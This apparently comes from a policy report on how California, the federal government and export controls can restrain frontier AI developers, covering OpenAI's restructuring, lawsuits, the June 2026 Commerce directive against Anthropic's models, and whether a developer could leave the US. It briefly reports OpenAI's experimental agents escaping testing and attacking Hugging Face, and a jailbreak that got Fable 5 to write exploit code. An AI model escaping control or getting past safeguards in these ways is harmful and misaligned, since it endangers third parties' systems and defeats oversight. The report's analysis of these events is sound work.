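The warnings about SB 1047 in August 2024 concerned companies moving out of California while continuing to sell there. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight California Democrats in Congress had warned a few days earlier that developers might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over the state's rules.

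Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had predicted the same exodus over the state's privacy law, and it never happened. He was right about the bill, but his reply does not quite answer Kwon, who had written about engineers and entrepreneurs leaving, since a founder who has not yet hired anyone can easily start a company in Austin.

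Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, so nobody found out which companies would have left if it had become law. OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco and later invested in new offices there. Anthropic, which had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, also stayed.

### The restructuring and the promise to stay

OpenAI's next dispute with California was about charity law. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to turn that arm into a new company in which investors would own ordinary shares. A charity cannot simply hand its assets to private owners, so Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reviewed the plan. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions campaigned against it. In May 2025 OpenAI conceded the main point and agreed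 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company.

That September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring, because investors could withdraw if they did not get shares in the new company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The Journal's sources, unnamed people close to OpenAI, described the move as a "last-ditch" option, according to the San Francisco news site SFist. OpenAI denied the report. The Decoder quotes a spokesperson as saying there were no concrete plans to move, while SFist reports that the spokesperson denied the company was considering it at all.

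It is hard to know how serious the executives were. Talk of leaving can put pressure on a regulator once a newspaper reports it, even if the company never makes a formal threat.

Leaving California would probably not have solved OpenAI's problem. The state's charity statute covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI had built up its assets in California as a charity, and Bonta could have gone to court to stop it from taking them elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a separate power over OpenAI because it was a Delaware nonprofit corporation (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Moving OpenAI's offices to Texas would not have affected her power, which depended on where OpenAI was incorporated.

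OpenAI could have disputed the extent of Bonta's authority. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, which would favour Delaware law. But in a letter to Bonta defending the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) left aside both the extent of his authority and the choice between Californian and Delaware law. OpenAI later signed an agreement whose preamble names it as an example of the out-of-state nonprofits that California supervises, and no court decided how far Bonta's authority went.

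The agreement is a memorandum of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on a long list of commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the new company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve what the company does on safety and security, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's staff every quarter.

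On paper, the agreement goes further than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which gives nobody the power to stop a release. But the committee that has this power under the agreement is part of OpenAI, and the agreement does not let Bonta order it to act.

OpenAI's promise to stay in California is weaker than Bonta made it sound. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he described a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". The memorandum says that the Foundation and the company will both have their headquarters in the state, but it makes this subject to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that OpenAI could pursue its mission better from Texas, they would have a respectable argument for moving.

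Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of California. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute. He cannot veto a move, but the notice period gives him time to ask a judge to intervene. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's written consent.

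The same paragraph says that OpenAI is "now able to expand its footprint in California" as a result of the agreement, which suggests that staying was part of the bargain. It is less clear whether talk of leaving got OpenAI better terms, since its largest concession came in May, four months before the Journal's report.

Critics thought Bonta had settled for too little. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation would hold about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and that OpenAI had not explained how the Foundation would stay independent. A year later the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, which is openly hostile to the company, found that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had appointed the second of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about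 six weeks before the agreement's deadline. The overlap matters because the Foundation's directors are supposed to restrain the company.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. It fell outside the disclosure rules of California's SB 53, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

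Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) linked the subpoena to incidents involving the company's models in general. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models five days before the subpoena and resumed the day after it. These dates come from the state's complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

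The state sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco on 16 November. On its title page, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two older laws, not SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second, the civil code's provision on public nuisances, covers unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. Polluting a river is a traditional example.

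The state argues that OpenAI misled people by promising that it tested its models under close supervision, and that it endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so failing to set up this monitoring might also break that law. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

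The older laws give Bonta more remedies than SB 53, which provides only civil penalties for a breach of its framework and reporting duties. In this suit he can ask for a court order changing how OpenAI works. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Civil penalties in this suit are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalties would be at most about $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted misleading statements by the number of Californians who received them, the penalties could be very large.

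OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in response that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office and did not threaten to leave.

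The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated before the suit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are true, officials may not get documents quickly even from a company headquartered in their state, although they can ask a local judge to order it to produce them.

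The case also shows that California has less direct power over AI developers than over driverless car companies. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) compares the OpenAI suit with an order the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the same month, which took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways with immediate effect. The department could act at once because a driverless car needs a state permit. Nobody needs a permit to train or test a model in California, so Bonta has to persuade a judge first.

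### What moving to Texas would change

Suppose OpenAI moved its headquarters to Austin tomorrow and went on selling ChatGPT to Californians. Most of California's powers over it would survive.

| Power | What it depends on | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Suing over misleading claims to Californians | Sales and statements in California | Unchanged |
| SB 53 | Computing and revenue, with some link to California in practice | Unchanged while OpenAI sells there |
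| Supervising the Foundation as a charity | Business or assets in California | Unchanged while it has either |
| October 2025 agreement | Both sides' consent | Still in force |
| Suing over unsafe testing | Conduct or harm in California | Weaker |
| Hearing claims unconnected with California | Headquarters | Lost |
| Making employees testify at a trial | Employees who live in California | Lost for those who move |

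Consumer law applies where a company sells its products, even if the company is based elsewhere. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, which is based in New Jersey, for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The state sued under the same Unfair Competition Law, and the court based the total on the number of misleading communications.

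OpenAI already faces this kind of suit from states where it has no headquarters. Florida sued it on 1 June 2026 over alleged harm from ChatGPT. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office asks a court to stop the company's practices in Florida and to hold Altman personally liable. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), which is four times as much as California wants. By Boone's count, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT before Bonta filed his case about testing.

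A suit over testing depends more on geography, because a model under test has no customers. The US Supreme Court held in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014) that a company can normally be sued on any subject only where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the claim must be connected with the state. The court applied this strictly to California in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017). It did not let people from other states sue there over a blood thinner they had bought and taken at home, even though the company had sold the same drug to many Californians.

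If OpenAI's researchers in Austin lost control of a model on computers in Abilene and it attacked Hugging Face, which is based in New York, California would struggle to explain why its courts should hear the case. It could argue that the escaped agents also endangered Californian computers. The present complaint similarly says that anything connected to the internet could be in danger. But a court might want evidence of a particular threat to California. Bonta does not have this problem because OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco.

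The move would also make evidence harder to get. California's courts can order state residents to testify at a trial, but they cannot normally summon someone from Texas. Bonta would often need help from a Texas court to question OpenAI's engineers.

Charity law gives attorneys general power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. Anthropic, Meta and Google have never been charities, so no attorney general could have reviewed their structure under that law or asked them to promise to stay in return for approval.

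### When a threat to leave is credible

Officials have reason to believe a company's threat to leave if it would be better off leaving. For that to be true, moving has to free the company from the rule, or at least from enforcement, and the benefit has to be worth more than the move costs.

OpenAI's talk of leaving in 2025 met the second condition, since the $19 billion at stake would have covered new offices and moving allowances many times over. It failed the first because moving would not have ended either state's review. A court fight over charitable assets might also have frightened off the investors behind that $19 billion. The SB 1047 warnings failed the first condition too, since the bill would still have applied to companies that left but kept selling in California. Altman's remark about leaving Europe met the first condition, but leaving would have been very expensive.

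Staff are the main thing OpenAI would lose by leaving California. Its largest known training site is already in Texas, so its computers are no obstacle to a move. In the preamble to the 2025 agreement, OpenAI credits much of its growth to being in California, with its talent and ideas. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI had an obvious reason to flatter the state. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so an engineer who did not want to move to Austin could join Anthropic, a short walk away in San Francisco.

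A company can reduce that cost by moving only its top managers. The Supreme Court held in *Hertz v. Friend* (2010) that, for purposes of federal jurisdiction, a company's headquarters is where its senior officers direct the business. A company could therefore move its headquarters to Austin by sending a few dozen people and leaving thousands of engineers in San Francisco. California's courts might then lose their power to hear claims unconnected with the state. But the company would give up most of the legal benefit of moving, because those courts would still have jurisdiction over what the engineers did in California and could still make them testify.

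A threat to leave can still work politically even if leaving would achieve little legally. The 2025 agreement says that OpenAI employs thousands of people in California and brings the state over $1 billion a year in economic benefits. California taxes personal income at rates of up to 13.3 per cent, so it also has a large stake in AI employees living there when their shares become valuable. A governor may not want to test whether a threat is a bluff. SFist suggested that OpenAI's departure would have embarrassed Newsom, who was preparing to run for president and did not want California to look hostile to business.

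But a threat to leave can also provoke officials into refusing to give way. When David Ellison, chief executive of the film company Paramount, threatened in August 2026 to move the company out of California, Bonta accused him of blackmail (Farah, 2026, *Paramount CEO threatens to relocate company from California*).

### xAI, and who has moved

Elon Musk's threats to leave deserve more attention because he has carried out several. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, after he fought with local officials over pandemic closures. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would also move to Texas, blaming a new California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047, the bill that opponents said would drive AI companies away.

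His AI company did not follow the others. SpaceX, now headquartered at Starbase in southern Texas, bought xAI in February 2026, but the AI business still has its main office in Palo Alto. Tesla did something similar in 2023, when it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto two years after leaving California. Even an owner who dislikes the state's politics and has moved three other companies has kept his AI developers near the people they want to hire.

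xAI is still subject to California law under this arrangement. In January 2026 Bonta ordered the company to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexual images of people without their consent. xAI sued California over a state law on disclosing training data, but it stayed in Palo Alto.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved out of California because of SB 53. SpaceX's departure cannot be an example, since Musk announced it more than a year before Newsom signed the law. SB 53 is also a weak test of whether regulation drives developers away, because it is so easy to comply with. A law that limited what developers could train, or made them wait for permission, would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

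OpenAI has even asked for a stricter law. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin calls this the first such request from a major AI developer, and notes that OpenAI had once fought the law. The company also called for independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. OpenAI made the request when California was about to investigate it, and the serious incidents it wanted covered were narrowly defined. Still, a company planning to leave California would have little reason to ask the state for stricter rules.

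## The June 2026 federal order against Anthropic's models

California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. The federal government moved much faster in June 2026, when it used an export rule to take two of Anthropic's newest models off the market in one evening. The models came back nineteen days later, before any court had ruled on whether the rule allowed their removal.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

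On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is mostly about hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", whereas SB 53 bases its definition on the amount of computing used to train a model.

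The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". Officials first planned on 90 days but cut the period to placate the industry, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. According to the same article, the order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners may have a model before everyone else. The 30 days could therefore end long before the public gets the model.

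One sentence of the order, which became famous after the events of the following week, says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This only stops officials from citing that section as a source of licensing power. It does not stop an agency from using powers it already has, and a later section expressly preserves all such powers.

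### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their own systems. Axios, as cited by 9to5Mac, reported that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release.

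Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day and left its older models running.

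The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

### How an export rule stopped use at home

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, US export rules treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A chip designer that needs a licence to send a blueprint to India generally also needs one to show the blueprint to an Indian engineer in its Texas office.

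The regulations do not count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card can see the blueprint without a licence.

The June letter required a licence for sending the models to any other country and, as quoted by 9to5Mac, for "all foreign persons within the country". Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans could still use Fable 5 in theory. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell an American user from a Canadian one. A deliberate breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

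Officials probably understood this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and chose export controls because it knew how Anthropic would have to respond. No official has confirmed this, but it fits the earlier attempt to stop the release altogether.

The same method may work less well next time. An AI developer could check who its customers are, as banks do. If it already knew which users were citizens or permanent residents, it could obey an identical letter and keep serving them. Losing its foreign customers would still be a severe penalty for a company of Anthropic's size, but the government could no longer use an export rule to keep its models from Americans.

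Staff are harder to replace than customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in their Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading developers were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. Still, locking out even a minority of the engineers would make it harder for a company to repair the fault that worried the government.

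### The models return, and OpenAI holds one back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating. On 26 June Commerce let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, may have come back first because officials cared mainly about who could use the model, and they could check a short list of American organisations one by one.

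Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these promises appears in a statute or a published regulation.

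On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to release it in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve customers individually. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

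OpenAI went ahead with its wider release on 9 July, after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official also said that the 2 June order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates the order's text.

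The official may be right about the law, because there is no known formal order to OpenAI. But two weeks earlier another company had released a model against the administration's wishes and had to withdraw it within three days, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even without an order. By agreeing, it also gave up any chance of a court challenge, since there was no order for a judge to review.

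The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether participating developers may also share models with foreign governments. The framework has no known rules for Chinese models that anyone can download.

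In late September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a further voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a sign that the US will stick to self-regulation. But the threat of export controls still stands behind the voluntary agreements. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in an interview that such controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

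### Did Commerce have the authority?

Commerce never published the June letter, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that act, Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. It has often sent these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's notice withdrawing the controls supports this explanation. As reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs the export rules, and lifted the licence requirement for "deemed" as well as ordinary exports.

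There are at least two reasons to doubt that the act stretches this far. First, Just Security describes the power to send these letters as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The reported worry about Fable 5 was hacking, which fits that purpose poorly unless Commerce found some other ground in the regulations. Second, earlier letters named particular buyers, while this one covered everyone except Americans and those whom the rules treat like them, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

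The third doubt is whether using Fable 5 is an export at all. A customer in Toronto receives answers, while the model's parameters and source code stay on a server. The deemed-export rule was written for people who see technology or source code, and a chatbot's customer normally sees neither. The supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on remotely rented chips, seem to have doubted that the export act already covered remote use. Commerce could reply that the answers may contain dangerous technical information, such as working attack code. It would have a stronger case with Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them presumably could see the code.

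Anthropic had little reason to test any of this in court. Congress exempted decisions under the export act from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so the company would have had to show that Commerce had gone beyond the act altogether or violated the Constitution. A constitutional claim would probably rest on free speech, and according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), it is unclear whether a model's parameters are speech. A lawsuit might also have lasted longer than the ban. Anthropic called the letter a misunderstanding, complied and negotiated. As a result, neither the government nor the next developer to get such a letter will have a court ruling to rely on.

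### The security case for acting

Officials had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public version is the same model with safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a technique that removes the safeguards for a wide range of tasks, would give a criminal with an ordinary subscription one of the best hacking tools in the world. Anthropic has said that perfect protection is probably impossible at present and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

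An unnamed official gave Axios a more specific reason, which Transformer's article also reports. The official said the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own systems and wanted the model locked down until then. This is a better argument than one based on the Amazon report alone, because defenders who find a weakness first can repair it before attackers use it. Even a short delay can therefore prevent damage, and the government did not need proof of a successful attack to justify wanting one.

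The public evidence for an emergency is thin. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on its own older models and on competitors' models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tried, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic obviously wanted that result. But it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented this, since CAISI is part of the department that had just banned its product and could contradict a false account.

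The directive was also badly matched to the danger. On its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital's security team could not. A rule about hacking would normally depend on how people use a model rather than on their nationality. The directive protected against American criminals only because Anthropic could not apply it as written.

Several critics object to how the government acted but accept that some action may have been right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Anthropic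 itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

### The charge of arbitrary power

Transformer called the resulting system arbitrary and reactive. The government had published no threshold that Fable 5 crossed, and it acted only once people were using the model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the process was "opaque, almost vibes-based", as relayed by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they would need to judge a model.

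Anthropic had particular reason to suspect that the administration held a grudge. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after a quarrel over how the military could use Claude, and the two sides were fighting in court. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models when other companies' models might have similar weaknesses. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and still had to hold back GPT-5.6, which weakens the case for a simple vendetta. But the suspicion remains, because OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers for its model, while Anthropic received a legal order on a Friday evening and lost all customers for its restricted models.

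Favouritism would be hard to detect in such a system. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as an early user of a new model and refusing the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access by August under unpublished criteria. A company left off the list would not know whether it had failed a test or lacked connections.

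The complaint about licensing also comes from the right. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation says it predicted, when Trump signed the June order, that the voluntary programme would really be compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress goes further, saying the directive starkly contradicts the order's promise not to create a licensing system. In fact, the order states only that one of its sections does not authorise such a system. Companies that had relied on the White House's general attitude to regulation might still feel misled.

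### The reaction abroad

The directive gave foreign competitors a selling point. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as offering access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

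Graylin and Rosenwasser, who collected these examples, treat all three announcements as responses to Washington. The marketing plainly was a response, at least in Sakana's case, but the models cannot have been, since nobody can train and test a competitive model that quickly. Z.ai presumably had GLM-5.2 ready already, and the US order gave it a selling point.

It is harder to say how many customers changed supplier. Foreign businesses learned that they could lose an American service they relied on between a Friday afternoon and that evening, and Graylin and Rosenwasser expect them to look for alternatives. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use downloadable models, which they could control themselves. A company following this advice might keep Claude for most work and a downloadable model in reserve. Anthropic would lose little business at first, but the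 next directive would have less effect because customers could switch to their reserve models.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody treats the quick reversal as evidence that the government could not keep up a ban while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the official who spoke to Axios had expected the lockdown to last only a few weeks, and the government got a new classifier and a list of promises before it ended. The government would have behaved in much the same way if it had always planned a short ban.

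### What the directive reached, and what it missed

The fourth step of the argument for a single national law was that a host state can compel the companies on its soil. The June 2026 order is the best evidence for this so far. The Commerce Department did not need a new statute, a judge or the consent of any other country. Customers in Berlin and Tokyo lost the models along with customers in Boston, because Anthropic controlled access for all of them and the American government could give orders to Anthropic. A market state such as Germany could have banned Fable 5 within its own borders, but it could not have switched the model off in the United States.

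The speed depended partly on how Anthropic sells its models. Customers use them through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the company could end all access at once. If people had downloaded copies, it could not have recalled them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes this point about published parameters in general, but thinks export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. To restrict an American open-weight model, Commerce would have to act before its release, when it may know least about what the model can do.

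The directive also came too late to affect how Anthropic had trained Fable 5, and American staff could keep using both models inside the company. If the danger had been a model escaping during a test, as OpenAI's agents did the following month, an export order issued three days after release could not have prevented it. Export controls could in principle apply earlier, such as to foreign engineers working on an unreleased model, and they might even stop a developer from taking its models abroad. Anthropic agreed to more testing because it wanted its product back, but export controls themselves work by forbidding transfers. Inspectors gain no right under them to examine a training run, and companies don't have to hire an auditor or report an accident.

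None of this bound Z.ai or Sakana, which were free to release their models that month. The case therefore supports a claim only about American developers, not the fifth step, which is that one legislature can bind every frontier developer.

### What a statute would add

Congress could give the executive an explicit power to block a dangerous model for everyone, so that officials would no longer have to use foreign access as a pretext. A developer could not then avoid the block by checking users' citizenship. The law could also define when the government may act and what it must prove, which would protect companies as well as the public. Trump or the next president can change or revoke the June order at any time, whereas a statute lasts until Congress repeals it.

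De Mooy sets out what a fair procedure would need. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether the government will review its model. The review should have a time limit, after which the developer should be free to release the model unless officials cite a legal power to stop the release. The developer should get written reasons and be able to appeal to a different authority. The public should at least learn how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. Some of this is compatible with secrecy. For decades the government published the key length at which export controls on encryption began, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

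The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, one of this year's proposals, uses a published threshold of 10^26 operations as its trigger, according to De Mooy. Developers can easily know in advance whether a model will reach that threshold, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability. The NSA's secret tests presumably measure that ability more directly, but developers cannot plan around them. De Mooy would use a public threshold to decide which models to examine and then test what those models can do. The act would also require transparency, independent audits and security testing, none of which an export order can impose directly.

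The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to override the president. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early, partial attempts at this. A September 2026 Senate draft would also let the federal government block models. Such a law would settle the dispute over whether Commerce read the export act too broadly, but not the one over free speech. Vagle argues that any licensing system for model parameters should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not courts decide that parameters are speech.

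The bills differ most in how they treat state law. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, includes a three-year preemption, during which federal law would displace state law. Two other House plans, both from November 2026, would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules.

Preemption could leave a frontier developer with fewer duties than it has now. If the final text displaced SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, Congress could replace them with a law that provides for inspections of data centres in every state, or it might remove Illinois's audits and offer only another voluntary review. The wording would also decide whether state attorneys general could keep using older laws, such as the consumer and nuisance laws in Bonta's suit against OpenAI.

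The November plans would let states go further, so a developer would face a federal minimum plus whatever the strictest state added. Extra disclosure rules would be a small burden, but training limits that differed from state to state would be a much larger one.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

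## Could a frontier company leave the United States?

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets federal inspectors halt a training run, and a leading developer in San Francisco announces that it will move to Toronto within a year to escape the law. In a February 2026 essay, Anders Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop such a move, and probably would.

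Woodruff is considering a complete departure. If a developer opened a head office in Toronto but kept renting computers from Amazon in Indiana, federal officials could give their orders to Amazon. To escape those orders, the developer would have to move its chips, money, model parameters and staff abroad, or replace them there. It could hardly do so in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know.

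### Chips

Export rules apply to goods that cross the border, even if nobody sells them, so a company that ships its own chips to its own data centre in Canada is exporting them. The chip controls have focused on China and certain other countries, so a developer might not need a licence to ship to Canada when it announced its move. But the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, and it would have time to do so while the developer dismantled its data centres.

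Smuggling would not work on the necessary scale. Woodruff notes that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Huawei's scheme to buy from TSMC was far larger, but it depended on TSMC not knowing who the real customer was. A well-known American company that had announced its move could not hide its identity behind a shell company.

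The published replies to Redwood Research are comments on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter argues that the location of existing chips won't matter after two years or so, because the developer could install newer ones abroad. The essay's answer is that the US government could press chip manufacturers to refuse the developer's orders by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The US did this to Huawei in 2020, when it tightened its rules on foreign-made chips for the company, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei survived with help from the Chinese government and Chinese suppliers. A developer in Toronto would have no comparable suppliers, and its usual supplier, Nvidia, is an American company that Commerce can give orders to directly.

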